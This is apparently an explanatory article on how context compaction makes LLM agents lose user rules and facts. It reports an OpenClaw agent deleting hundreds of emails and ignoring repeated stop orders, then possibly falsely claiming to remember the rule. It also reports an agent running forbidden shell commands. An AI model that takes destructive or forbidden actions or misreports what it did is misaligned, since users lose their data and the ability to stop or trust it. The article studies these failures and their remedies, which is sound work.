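On the real inbox, the agent started deleting. Yue's screenshot shows it announcing a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its keep list. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It carried on until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes. The agent later put the damage at hundreds of emails trashed or archived. (A speaker at a trade fair in Barcelona, whom Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes, said it had deleted the entire inbox, which is more than Yue reported.)

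Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to her, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* presents it as fact. Nobody appears to have published the compaction summary, so outsiders can't check whether her instruction was missing from it.

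Her account is plausible, since the rule existed only in the chat and a full inbox takes up a lot of context. But it doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop. Those messages came after the deletions had begun, and OpenClaw keeps recent messages intact when it compacts. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have read them and continued anyway. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command consisting of the single word "stop", but her messages were all longer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's text files, and might have missed one.

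### Whether the agent remembered

Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction "to not action on anything until I approve". She added that it seemed to have been deleting her emails without approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it."

Her question put the rule back in the agent's input, so a model that had never received the original instruction could have written the same reply. The reply adds details such as the archiving and the number of emails, but these concern the agent's own actions and could have come from its recent commands. The only possible trace of the original instruction is the agent's admission that it hadn't shown her "the plan first". That resembles her request for suggestions, but it is also a natural way to expand on the word "approve".

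If Yue's account is right, "I remember" was false and the agent was repeating what she had just told it, unless it had since looked the instruction up. That was possible in principle, because the full conversation stays on disk after compaction, according to OpenClaw's documentation, but no account mentions the agent doing it. If the rule had instead survived in the summary, the reply could be true, but then losing the rule can't have caused the deletions. A question such as "What did I tell you about this inbox?" would have been a better test, because it doesn't contain the answer.

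The agent also promised that it wouldn't happen again, and wrote the rule into a file called MEMORY.md. The promise is useful only because that file survives compaction. According to its documentation, OpenClaw automatically reminds the agent before each compaction to save important notes to such files. If that reminder ran in Yue's session and her account is right, the agent didn't save her instruction.

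### A controlled version of the incident

A controlled experiment later in 2026 showed that compaction can cause this kind of failure. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. (This is a different group from the Wang, Mahajan and colleagues who inserted foreign text into models' replies.) In one message, the user asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, told it "don't act until I tell you to", and then asked it to continue until it had covered everything. The agent had a deletion tool that worked without further approval.

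A scripted user kept telling the agent to continue. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it once, using Pi's compaction prompt, which OpenClaw also uses. The agent then resumed from the summary and another message such as "Keep going". None of these messages authorized a deletion. Wang and colleagues made 20 summaries this way and continued each with five different phrases, for 100 sessions. They then repeated the 100 continuations with the rule restated in the first message after compaction.

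| | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| After compaction | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| – rule missing from the summary | 75 | 28 | 37% |
| – rule present in the summary | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| After compaction, rule restated | 100 | 13 | 13% |

The agent was between four and five times as likely to delete something when the summary lacked the rule. However, the sessions aren't independent, because five sessions share each summary. The 25 sessions with the rule come from only five summaries, and two or three unusual summaries could shift the rates considerably. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 20 separate runs, but that would still happen about one time in eight if the true deletion rate were 10 percent.

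Restating the rule gives better evidence, because both sets of continuations started from the same summaries and mailbox. Adding that one sentence cut the number of sessions with a deletion from 30 to 13, so the missing rule must have caused many of the deletions.

Losing the instruction didn't cause all of the deletions. In one of the 13 remaining cases, the agent itself wrote a statement resembling approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight. Compaction may have removed something else that had kept the agent from deleting emails, such as its own long record of making suggestions and deleting nothing.

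### Side constraints

Wang and colleagues call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint. A side constraint governs how the model carries out a task and still applies in later turns. Removing it doesn't change the task's goal, but it does change which actions are acceptable. The team wrote 15 examples, three of each of five types.

| Type | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the model may do | Draft emails but let the user send them |
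| Information | What it may include or pass on | Never write the user's phone number in a file |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Always search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several good options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use only bullet points |

Losing such a rule can make an agent more careful rather than more dangerous. For example, one of the action rules tells the model *not* to ask for confirmation before running commands.

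For the main tests, they used 150 histories of about 100,000 tokens each: 50 chats, 50 sessions with a tool-using agent, and 50 long research tasks. They added one rule to the first user message of each history, preceded by the words "For the rest of this session". After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the shortened context still contained the rule. A human annotator checked 50 of these verdicts and agreed with all of them.

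| Method of compaction (percent of rules retained) | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes single tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Pi's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
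| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline figure is an average retention of 17 percent, which matches the mean of these 24 numbers. It therefore includes two methods that don't write a summary and were very unlikely to keep a rule from the first message. The open-weight models that do write one averaged 9 percent, and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50 percent, even though its histories were more than twice as long. The leading models of late 2026 may well do better, but Wang and colleagues didn't test them because of the cost.

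Pi's prompt asks for a section on constraints and preferences, while Anthropic's doesn't specifically mention them. The section helped a lot in the research and tool-use histories but not at all in the chats. Each chat history combined about 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer might reasonably have treated a rule from the first one as out of date, even though the rule was worded to cover the rest of the session. The open-weight models still lost at least four in five rules in the research histories, which were mostly single, continuous sessions.

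To find out how much a lost rule changes behavior, Wang and colleagues let GPT-OSS-120B respond freely, with tools, to requests that tested six of the rules. It complied 73.4 percent of the time with the full history, 31.8 percent after compaction, and 27.8 percent when the history had never contained the rule. When they placed the rule directly after the summary, compliance was 99.7 percent. They combine such figures into a measure called effective retention:

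effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the rule) / (compliance with the rule added after the summary − compliance without the rule)

Here it is between 5 and 6 percent. Replacing the first term with the full-history figure gives 63 percent. So the rule had already lost some of its effect in the long history, before compaction, and compaction removed most of the rest.

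### Rules from real coding tasks

A rule planted by an experimenter is unrelated to the surrounding conversation, which might make it easier to lose. Wang and colleagues therefore also collected 126 rules from real GitHub issues, along with records of coding agents working on those issues. One rule is that the developer should ignore certain runtime errors about sending tracing information.

No method kept more than 28.6 percent of these rules. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the planted rules but 17.5 percent of these, because agents sometimes restated a rule while they worked.

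The loss seems to have done less harm here. After LLMLingua-2 had removed nearly all the rules, the model still chose the compliant option 80.2 percent of the time, compared with 97.6 percent when the rule was added back. The right choice may often have been obvious, or visible in the work the agent had already done. The agents had the rule from the start, so these results can't show how often the model would have complied if it had never had the rule.

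### Long histories and short summaries

Summaries hardly get longer as the text they replace grows. When GPT-OSS-120B used Pi's prompt on the tool-use histories, its summaries averaged 533 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 for one of 100,000, so the history replaced by each summary token rose from about 19 tokens to 158. Retention on these histories reached about 90 percent at the shorter length and was 36.3 percent at the longer one.

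Lack of space can't be the whole reason, because "don't act until I tell you to" would take up only a small part of even a 500-token summary. The summarizer has to pick that sentence out of a much longer text, and the sentence's position affects whether it does. The table shows the share of rules that GPT-OSS-120B retained with Pi's prompt on the tool-use histories.

| Position of the rule | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
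|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle user message | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

The instruction to write a summary comes at the very end, so Wang and colleagues think the rule's distance from it is what matters. The results fit this explanation, since halving the history brings an early rule much closer to the end and leaves a late one where it was. This is a problem for anyone in Yue's position, because people naturally give a rule before a long job begins, and the job then puts tens of thousands of tokens between the rule and the request for a summary.

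Users can make a rule slightly more likely to survive compaction. Calling it an important constraint raised retention from 9.1 to 22.0 percent with Anthropic's prompt. Repeating it helped up to about ten times, with little further gain after thirty. Compacting earlier would also make each summary more likely to keep the rule, but a long session would then need more summaries, and each one could lose it. Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* that violations rose from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds of compaction.

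### Company policies and the model that writes the summary

Chen's June 2026 study tested policies that an organization might give its agent, such as never sending email outside the company. Each session stated a policy, continued with harmless work, and ended with a request that the policy forbade. A program then checked the agent's final tool call for a violation. The study used nine policies and seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

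When the full history included the policy, no model violated it in any of the 189 runs. After one compaction, models violated it in 30 percent of runs, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. With no policy, models did the forbidden task in 47 percent of runs. DeepSeek did it more often after compaction (59 percent) than with no policy (37 percent). Chen argues that a summary can make the forbidden task look normal, but with 27 runs in each condition, the difference could also be chance.

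Three other models judged whether the policy had survived in 81 of the compacted contexts, with the majority deciding. One of them marked every policy as lost, so a policy counted as surviving only if both of the others said it had. There were no violations in the 18 contexts where the policy had survived, and violations in 40 percent of the other 63.

An experiment with GLM-5.1 isolates the cause more directly. The model never broke the policy when it had the uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, but broke it 60 percent of the time after a summary that omitted the policy. When Chen put the policy back into that summary, the violations fell to zero.

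Chen also had one model write the summary and another continue from it. The table shows the percentage of runs with a violation.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM had seemed unaffected in the main test, but it violated the policy in about half the runs when another model had written the summary. Each cell has only 15 runs, though the pattern by row is strong. Having a cheaper model write the summary, as Anthropic's API allows, may change how well the main agent follows its rules.

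Compaction raised violations by 50 points for arbitrary company policies, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against actions such as reading out a customer's social security number. Because of their training, models often refuse the second kind of request even without the rule, so the smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean the summaries kept those rules better.

The 30 percent figure comes from deliberately harsh compaction. When Chen lowered the summary limit from 300 words to 15, policy survival fell from 88 to 23 percent and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. Few real products would use a 15-word summary, but Chen's histories were also far shorter than those of Wang and colleagues. Wang's summaries ran to several hundred tokens and still lost most of the rules.

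### Why the agent doesn't stop to ask

After compaction, the agent has a summary that looks like a complete description of its task. Pi's prompt requires fixed headings for the goal, the user's constraints and preferences, progress, decisions, next steps and other critical context. If the summarizer finds no constraints, it must write "(none)". So a summarizer that misses the user's rule could add a false statement that the user set no constraints, instead of just omitting the rule.

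In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the summary dropped the rule and described the task as deleting promotional and spam email, although the user had asked only for suggestions. The scripted user told the agent to continue, and it deleted ten messages. Something similar could easily have happened to Yue, whose agent was archiving mail from other accounts in the same session. A short summary of that work might well have extended the permission to all her inboxes.

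The agent would need some reason to suspect that a rule was missing before it could ask about it. Its input could be the same if the user had wanted the emails deleted from the start. The agent could reason that a rule might have existed because summaries are incomplete, but Min and colleagues found that models often fail to reason this way.

General caution can also lead an agent to ask before deleting anything, even if it hasn't noticed that an instruction is missing. That may be why nothing was deleted in 47 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing, though some of those sessions' summaries may have kept the word "suggest". Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen asked the agents whether an earlier instruction might be missing, so their experiments measure how the loss affects behavior but don't test whether agents notice it.

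### Storing rules separately

One remedy is to store rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting rule into a separate list. The harness then added the list after the summary. Processing a whole history took at most 13 seconds.

| | Rules in the summary | Rules in the list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, summary and list |
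|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Compliance was measured as a choice between two responses, so guessing would score 50 percent. Just telling the summarizer to preserve every lasting rule had a much smaller effect. On the chats, this instruction raised retention from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-30B.

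The planted rules suited this method. They began with "For the rest of this session", and the small model was told to record only rules that clearly continue to apply and to ignore instructions about the current task. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" was part of a request about one inbox, so the small model might not have recorded it. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun their inbox experiment with the list. They report results only for planted rules, and they don't report how often the small model recorded something that wasn't a rule.

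The list grows as the user adds rules, but the published design has no step for removing one, so an outdated rule can cause trouble too. If Yue had reviewed and approved the suggestions, "don't act" would have stayed on the list, and the agent would have had to work out that it no longer applied. Files that survive compaction can have the same problem, as her search for leftover "be proactive" instructions illustrates.

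Chen's version, called constraint pinning, puts the exact wording of the policy back into the context after every compaction. It reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. Agents completed 99 percent of permitted actions with pinning and 90 percent with the policy in the ordinary history, so pinning didn't make them refuse legitimate requests. Because the method needs a rule it can quote, it can't protect an expectation that the user never put into words.

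That zero is hard to reconcile with the 13 sessions in which Wang and colleagues' agent deleted email right after the user had restated the rule. The difference in tasks probably explains it. Chen's agents each made one decision about one request, while the email agent worked through hundreds of messages and had many chances to break the rule.

The effect of compaction also depends on where a rule is stored. In another of Chen's tests, compaction caused no additional violations when the policy was in the system prompt, which the harness preserves. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the policy was a user instruction and by 45 when it was an entry from the agent's memory. According to Earendil, Pi sends files such as AGENTS.md separately from the conversation history, so rules in them survive compaction, as they do in Claude Code's project file. But if the agent reads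 the same file as an ordinary tool result, the contents become part of the history and can be lost.

For deletions, the harness could enforce the rule itself by asking the user before it runs the command. That would have prevented all 30 violations in the inbox experiment, whatever the summaries contained. But this is only practical for rules about specific tools. A program can't easily check whether an agent has cited a primary source or kept every form of a client's name out of its replies.

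## Facts lost in compaction: when models admit the loss and when they fill it in

An agent may never have a reason to look for a rule it has lost, but a lost fact is more likely to come up again, because a user asks for it or the next step depends on it. The model must then admit the loss or fill it in. In one experiment, a model admitted every loss and invented nothing. In other tests, agents acted on details that nobody had given them, but many of those details were already in the summary, and the agent couldn't easily tell they were false.

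### Twenty questions about 2,000 drug facts

In *Facts as First-Class Objects* (March 2026), Zahn and Chana gave Claude 2,000 made-up facts about drugs, such as how strongly compound DRG-0042 binds to target TGT-017. Claude then summarized the facts, reducing them from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. When asked for 20 of the facts, chosen at random, it answered 8 correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 12.

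This is the clearest published case of honest abstention after compaction, but the test was small. Zahn and Chana ran it once, with one set of facts, and only the 12 lost facts gave the model a chance to invent an answer. A model that invents an answer for one lost fact in five would still invent none in 12 about one time in fifteen.

The questions were also easy to decline. Each one named a compound and asked for a number, so the model could check whether the summary contained that number. The compounds were made up for the test, so the model had nothing to base a guess on.

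The 8 correct answers are harder to explain than the 12 abstentions. If 40 percent of all the facts had survived, the summary would have held 800 of them in 3,000 characters. That is fewer than four characters per fact, too few for a value such as 47.3, let alone the compound's name. In another test in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nothing correctly from summaries that were only 5, 10 or 20 times shorter than the original. Its results don't separate abstentions from wrong answers, so they can't show whether the model admitted the loss or filled it in.

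In the same paper, Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual project decisions in a long conversation, such as retrying a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. After three rounds of compaction, 53 percent of the decisions were gone. They report that the model then followed the usual defaults without mentioning the loss, but they did not count these replacements, so it is unclear how consistently this happened.

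Either of two differences between the tests could explain why the model abstained in only one. A retry limit has a customary value the model could use, unlike an imaginary compound. The model was also working on the project rather than answering a question about the retry limit. Asking directly for the retry limit after compaction would help to separate these explanations.

### Answering a question and writing an email

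In *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* (November 2026), Miao, Zhu and Jiang compared the two situations using the same models and the same missing information. They had a model translate an English message to customer support into a note in another language, then deleted the message and had the same model work from the note.

The translation often has to specify something that the English doesn't. In Spanish, the "exhausted" in "I was exhausted" becomes *agotado* if the speaker is a man and *agotada* if she is a woman, and Mandarin has separate words for an older and a younger brother. The two messages in each of the 300 pairs differed only in whether the sender had stated the attribute. In one task, the model answered a question about the attribute and could choose "not stated". In the other, it wrote a short English email handing the case over to a colleague, and could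 stay neutral by writing "they" or "brother".

Precision here is the share of the model's claims that the original message supported, and recall is the share of stated attributes that the model recovered. The figures combine results from five open-weight models with 4 to 31 billion parameters.

| Percent | Message kept | Only the note kept |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: precision | 99.1 | 89.8 |
| Questions: recall | 90.0 | 34.2 |
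| Emails: precision | 92.6 | 62.1 |
| Emails: recall | 85.5 | 23.6 |

When the message hadn't stated the attribute, the models gave one anyway in about 4 percent of their answers and about 14 percent of their emails. Four of the five models did this more often in emails, including Qwen3.5-9B, which did it in 0.7 percent of answers and 22.7 percent of emails. The exception was Gemma-4-12B, at 13.3 percent of answers and 8.0 percent of emails. So a model that abstains when offered the option may still include an unsupported detail in a longer text when nobody has asked about that detail.

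The models' caution lowered their recall. After the deletion, they recovered about a third of the attributes that senders *had* stated, mostly because they treated the gendered word as routine grammar and answered "not stated". That was a reasonable guess from the note, but it was wrong about the sender's message. Claude's reply in the drug experiment was safer, because "I don't have that information" makes no claim about what the earlier text contained.

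### Correct answers without evidence

A test that counts only wrong answers can miss lucky guesses. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such guesses using FEVER, a collection of factual claims paired with documents that support or refute them. They cut each document to a quarter of its sentences and asked GPT-6 Luna about claims that had not been used to choose those sentences.

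Each answer received two scores. The first measured whether the model gave the verdict that the full document supports. The second measured whether it gave the verdict that the remaining text supports, which is "not enough info" if all the evidence is gone. Keeping the sentences relevant to one known claim, instead of random ones, raised the first score on the other claims by 25.2 points but didn't detectably change the second.

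It may have relied on what it learned in training or on hints in related sentences. Either way, its accuracy overstated how much evidence had survived. Zahn and Chana's made-up compounds avoid this problem, since a model can't get their values from anywhere else.

Yao and colleagues also asked the model directly whether a shortened passage contained the information needed to answer a question. In one example, the question was what happened to the poet Pushkin in 1820. When the remaining sentences described his early publications, the model gave a probability of 0.00 that the passage was sufficient. It gave 1.00 for a different selection of sentences that included the one about his transfer from the capital.

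They chose that example as an illustration, but the check also gave lower scores in general to questions whose evidence was missing. It was less useful for deciding when to return to the full text. Rereading the text for the lowest-scoring quarter of questions corrected only somewhat more answers than rereading it for a random quarter. The check also needs a question, because without one the passage about Pushkin's publications looks complete.

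### Three different errors

When an agent states something false after compaction, the error may have started in the summary or in the agent's own response. Suppose Ana writes that her guest is allergic to peanuts, but the summarizer changes this to shellfish. The shopping assistant then reads the summary and suggests crushed peanuts for the salad. The assistant's suggestion is a mistake, but the invented fact came from the summarizer.

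Now suppose the summary mentions only "a food allergy", and the assistant guesses, telling Ana that her guest can't eat shellfish. This is the only one of the three errors in which a model filled in a visible gap. The summarizer still had Ana's message when it wrote "shellfish", and the assistant that relied on its summary had no sign that anything was wrong.

Grammar can cause the first error even in a careful translation. When a message didn't specify the attribute, the models in Miao and colleagues' test chose one form in 52.5 percent of their notes. The rate was 74 percent for gender and 78 percent for the relative age of siblings. In Japanese, where polite forms can indicate seniority but don't have to, models added seniority in only 14.5 percent of notes.

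### Tom Thumb and Jeffrey Hudson

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, May 2026) includes a trace in which the first two errors occur together. A web-browsing agent had to find a publication about sideshow performers, one of whom was 18 inches tall. The agent had already identified this performer as Tom Thumb when compaction began, but the summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead. From then on the agent searched for Hudson and never returned to the correct lead.

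Chen and colleagues describe the new name as fabricated, but Jeffrey Hudson was a real person, a 17th-century English court dwarf who reportedly stood about 18 inches tall. The summarizer may have replaced a finding from the history with something from its training data that fitted the description. Such an error is especially hard to catch because a search for Hudson's height would seem to confirm it.

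In another trace, a coding agent was supposed to remove calls to a function from one file and leave a second file alone. The summary instead contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. But about 90 percent of failures came from omissions alone, as when a summary left out the correct one of three candidates and the agent went on to check the other two. The remaining 10 percent or so involved false content, with or without an omission.

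An agent can't easily discover such an error from its own progress, because every later step starts from the summary. If the summary has the wrong name, the agent's searches will look sensible but be about the wrong person. Chen and colleagues therefore let the agent continue on the full history for a few steps while another model call writes the summary. A judge then compares those steps with the summary. If the agent's next step is to look for publications about Tom Thumb but the summary names Jeffrey Hudson, the judge can reject the summary before the agent uses it.

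This works only if errors show up quickly, and they mostly did. In coding tasks, 88 percent of the errors had a visible effect within three steps, and in browsing tasks all of them did within two. With the check, agents solved between 1.3 and 8.8 percentage points more tasks than with ordinary compaction. On coding tasks, writing the summary in parallel without the check brought almost no improvement, so the gain came from comparing the summary with something written independently of it. The agents ran on two open-weight models with 9 and 36 billion parameters, and larger models may write better summaries.

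### Acting on the summary's to-do list

Summaries also contain plans, which can be wrong in ways that a list of facts can't. For *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from agent software in October 2026, and 21 of them call for decisions or next steps. The summarizer therefore has to work out what the agent should do next, and the agent later reads the result alongside established facts.

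GPT-5.6 Luna, using OpenClaw's compaction prompt, attempted 90 tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps, three times each. Of the 44 failed runs, 9 were excluded because the benchmark's own solution was faulty. In 29 of the remaining 35, the model caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary.

| Entry behind the failed action | Runs |
|---|---|
| No earlier output from the apps supported it | 22 |
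| An earlier output contradicted it | 3 |
| An earlier output supported it | 4 |
| No summary entry involved | 6 |

In one task, the user wanted to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary changed this to an instruction to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. In another, the user wanted a refund, and the summary added an instruction to report the resulting transaction. The agent answered with a transaction number, although the task required no answer.

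Min and Chen classed an entry as unsupported if it had no source in the apps' outputs or the previous summary. They didn't count the user's instruction as a source, so an entry that correctly repeats the instruction is also unsupported. This helps explain why 86.1 percent of entries about the user's pending requests were unsupported, compared with 3.4 percent of names, numbers and other exact identifiers. Unsupported entries were correct about as often as supported ones (90.6 versus 92.2 percent).

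The figure of 29 out of 35 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because agents in successful runs presumably carry out summary entries too. The failures came from only ten types of task, and one type accounts for nine failures. Language models did the annotation, although two independent rounds agreed in every run on whether the action followed a summary entry.

Removing the unsupported entries gives better evidence that they do harm. On a separate set of tasks in the same apps, removing them raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 76.8 to 82.1 percent, compared with 84.1 percent without compaction. Across two models and two benchmarks, success rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three of the four combinations and fell by 1.0 point in the other.

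These agents could have caught some of the errors, because OpenClaw's compaction kept the user's original instruction in the context. The words "as per their request" were still there when the agent sent the whole list. One user asked for a copy of a habit log with one change, to show that they had not meditated that day. The summary told the agent to leave meditation out, and in two of three runs the agent deleted the line instead of changing the entry to "no". In the third run, the agent got the task right with the same summary, so a false entry makes an error more likely but not certain.

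The usual measurements don't reliably show how often summarizers invent things, because they confuse invention with omission. *EffComp* (2026) compared shortened texts with their originals and counted those that the original didn't fully support. The rate was 53 percent for a method that rewrites the text and 25 percent for one that only selects parts of it and so can't add words. Selecting words can change what a sentence means, but part of the 25 percent probably reflects errors by the judges. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) manually checked 30 heavily shortened summaries with low scores and found that a judge had often treated missing details as fabrication.

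### A guess about a lost scene

*Why did Claude suddenly forget what had happened in a long chat?* (EshAlora, October 2026) is a user's account of playing through a thriller with Claude models in a single chat of more than 6,000 messages. The app had compacted the chat several times. After a compaction on September 29, Claude Opus 5.5 picked up the current scene but was missing events from a few scenes earlier. It guessed at one of them and was wrong.

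The user then asked whether the model could see anything from the past. It replied that it couldn't see the earlier text and had only "a brief summary the system made" and its own notes. The user's data export supports this, since the transcript file available to the model began at 3:53 that morning, when the compaction happened.

The same model invented a detail and, when asked, correctly described what it lacked. Miao and colleagues found a similar contrast between emails and questions in their test. Continuing the story called for a plausible event, and the model's access to the past became the subject only when the user asked about it. The chatbots that played Hangman without a secret word also admitted they had none when the researchers asked directly. A single account can't show how often Opus 5.5 does either, and fiction may encourage guessing more than other work does.

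### What notices tell the model

Some harnesses remove text without any notice. In *RAMPART* (2026), a memory system for agents, a model neither used nor mentioned a tool after the system removed the tool's description from the model's context. Many deployed systems give one of four kinds of notice.

| Notice | What the model learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder for a cleared tool result | A result stood here, and usually which request produced it | What the result contained |
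| Introduction to a summary | The text below is a summary | Which details are missing or wrong |
| Pointer to a stored transcript | The full history is in a file | Which part of the file matters now |
| Warning before clearing | Text is about to disappear | Which part it will need later |

A placeholder is most informative when the model can still see the request for the cleared result and can repeat it. Anthropic lets developers clear the requests too, which leaves the model with much less information about what is missing. The API also tells the developer's program how many results and tokens it cleared, but doesn't include those counts in the model's input.

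In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), coding agents fetched deleted outputs again but fetched retained ones no more often than usual. That doesn't prove they noticed a deletion, because an agent that needs a file and can't see its contents will open it whether or not it knows it has done so before. Recovery can also lengthen runs, which grew to four times their normal length with the most aggressive deletion. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), failed agents whose summary had dropped something critical were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat work than other failed agents.

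It is less clear whether the placeholder itself helps. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary summaries combined with clearing old tool results, which were replaced with the text "[Old tool result content cleared]". On a benchmark where agents reproduce machine-learning research, scores stayed close to those with summaries alone. The paper also cites a 29 percent improvement that Anthropic reported for clearing tool results in an internal search test. Neither result compares the same deletion with and without a placeholder. AbsenceBench's experiment with deleted lines made that comparison, and the placeholders helped, but the model also had the original text.

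The text that introduces a summary to the model can encourage more or less trust in it. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the introduction from OpenAI's Codex, which tells the model that another language model started the task and wrote a summary, and that it should build on this work and avoid duplicating it. That may save time, but it doesn't warn the model about possible omissions and gives it some reason not to check for them. Another agent, Hermes, uses a more cautious introduction that, according to Min and Chen, tells the model to treat the summary as background and "NOT as active instructions". They cite this as a sign that developers have run into the problem, not as evidence that the wording solves it.

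Anthropic can also warn Claude before clearing old results, if the developer has given the model a memory tool for saving notes. The text is still in the context at that point, so the model can copy details into its notes, but it has to predict which ones it will need. In its advice on context engineering, Anthropic warns that the importance of a lost detail may become clear only later, and its documentation lists tasks that need precise recall of early details as a poor fit for compaction.

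### Stored transcripts

Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary, so that the model could look up a detail when it needed it without having to predict anything. This brought no clear gain for any model. On the research benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, though each score comes from at most six runs.

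The agents in their benchmarks may have had little need for a transcript, because the goal never changed and the agents' own files preserved most of their progress. But when a user keeps adding information in a conversation, the conversation may be the only record of it.

An agent that needs particular facts may search for them even without a pointer to where they are stored. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), repeated summaries had dropped ten facts that the agent was supposed to put in its final report. The agent found them in the harness's saved session files and copied them. Shell commands were forbidden in every phase of the task, but the agent used 260, including 38 for this search. It could tell exactly what was missing from the instruction to report ten facts, which it couldn't do from a general notice.

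A harness can also search on the model's behalf. In a test on 94 conversations, *LANTERN* (2026) found that a summary preserved 63.1 percent of the facts, while passages retrieved from a stored archive contained 78.3 percent in the same amount of space. The test measured whether the facts were in the context, not whether a model answered correctly or admitted that something was missing.

A pointer can also fail because the file it points to is incomplete. After four earlier compactions of EshAlora's chat, a system note had told Claude that the full conversation was in a transcript. By September 29, the transcript went back only as far as the latest compaction. Claude also tried a tool for reading past chats, but said it returned only a message that the content was redacted because a safety filter had flagged the chat. In the end, the user retold the important events.

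### Marking the missing detail

A notice that appears after every compaction is the same whether the summary kept everything important or dropped a guest's allergy. It can justify general caution, but it doesn't identify which statement to doubt. Rereading the whole transcript after each notice would undo the compaction by putting the full text back into context.

To search a transcript for something specific, the model needs a clue about what to look for. Ana's summary contains the word "allergy", and a search for it would find the mention of peanuts. The summary omits that she wanted to see the shopping list first, and nothing in it would prompt the model to search for that.

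Miao and colleagues tried marking each detail separately. They told the model to write both forms, as in *agotado/a*, whenever the message didn't specify the attribute, and told the later reader that a single form was a verified fact. A program also checked the note against the message before deleting the message. Gemma-4-31B could then tell a stated attribute from one that the grammar had forced on the note, and its recall on the questions rose from 23.7 to 84.7 percent while precision stayed near 99 percent.

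This went wrong with the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, which often failed to follow the instruction. Even after the program's corrections, 20.7 percent of its notes on open cases had a single form. Because the reader was now told to trust those forms, the share of open cases in which it reported the attribute as known rose from 2.3 to 27.0 percent. Miao and colleagues recommend giving the reader that instruction only if the model writing the notes rarely uses a single form for an open case.
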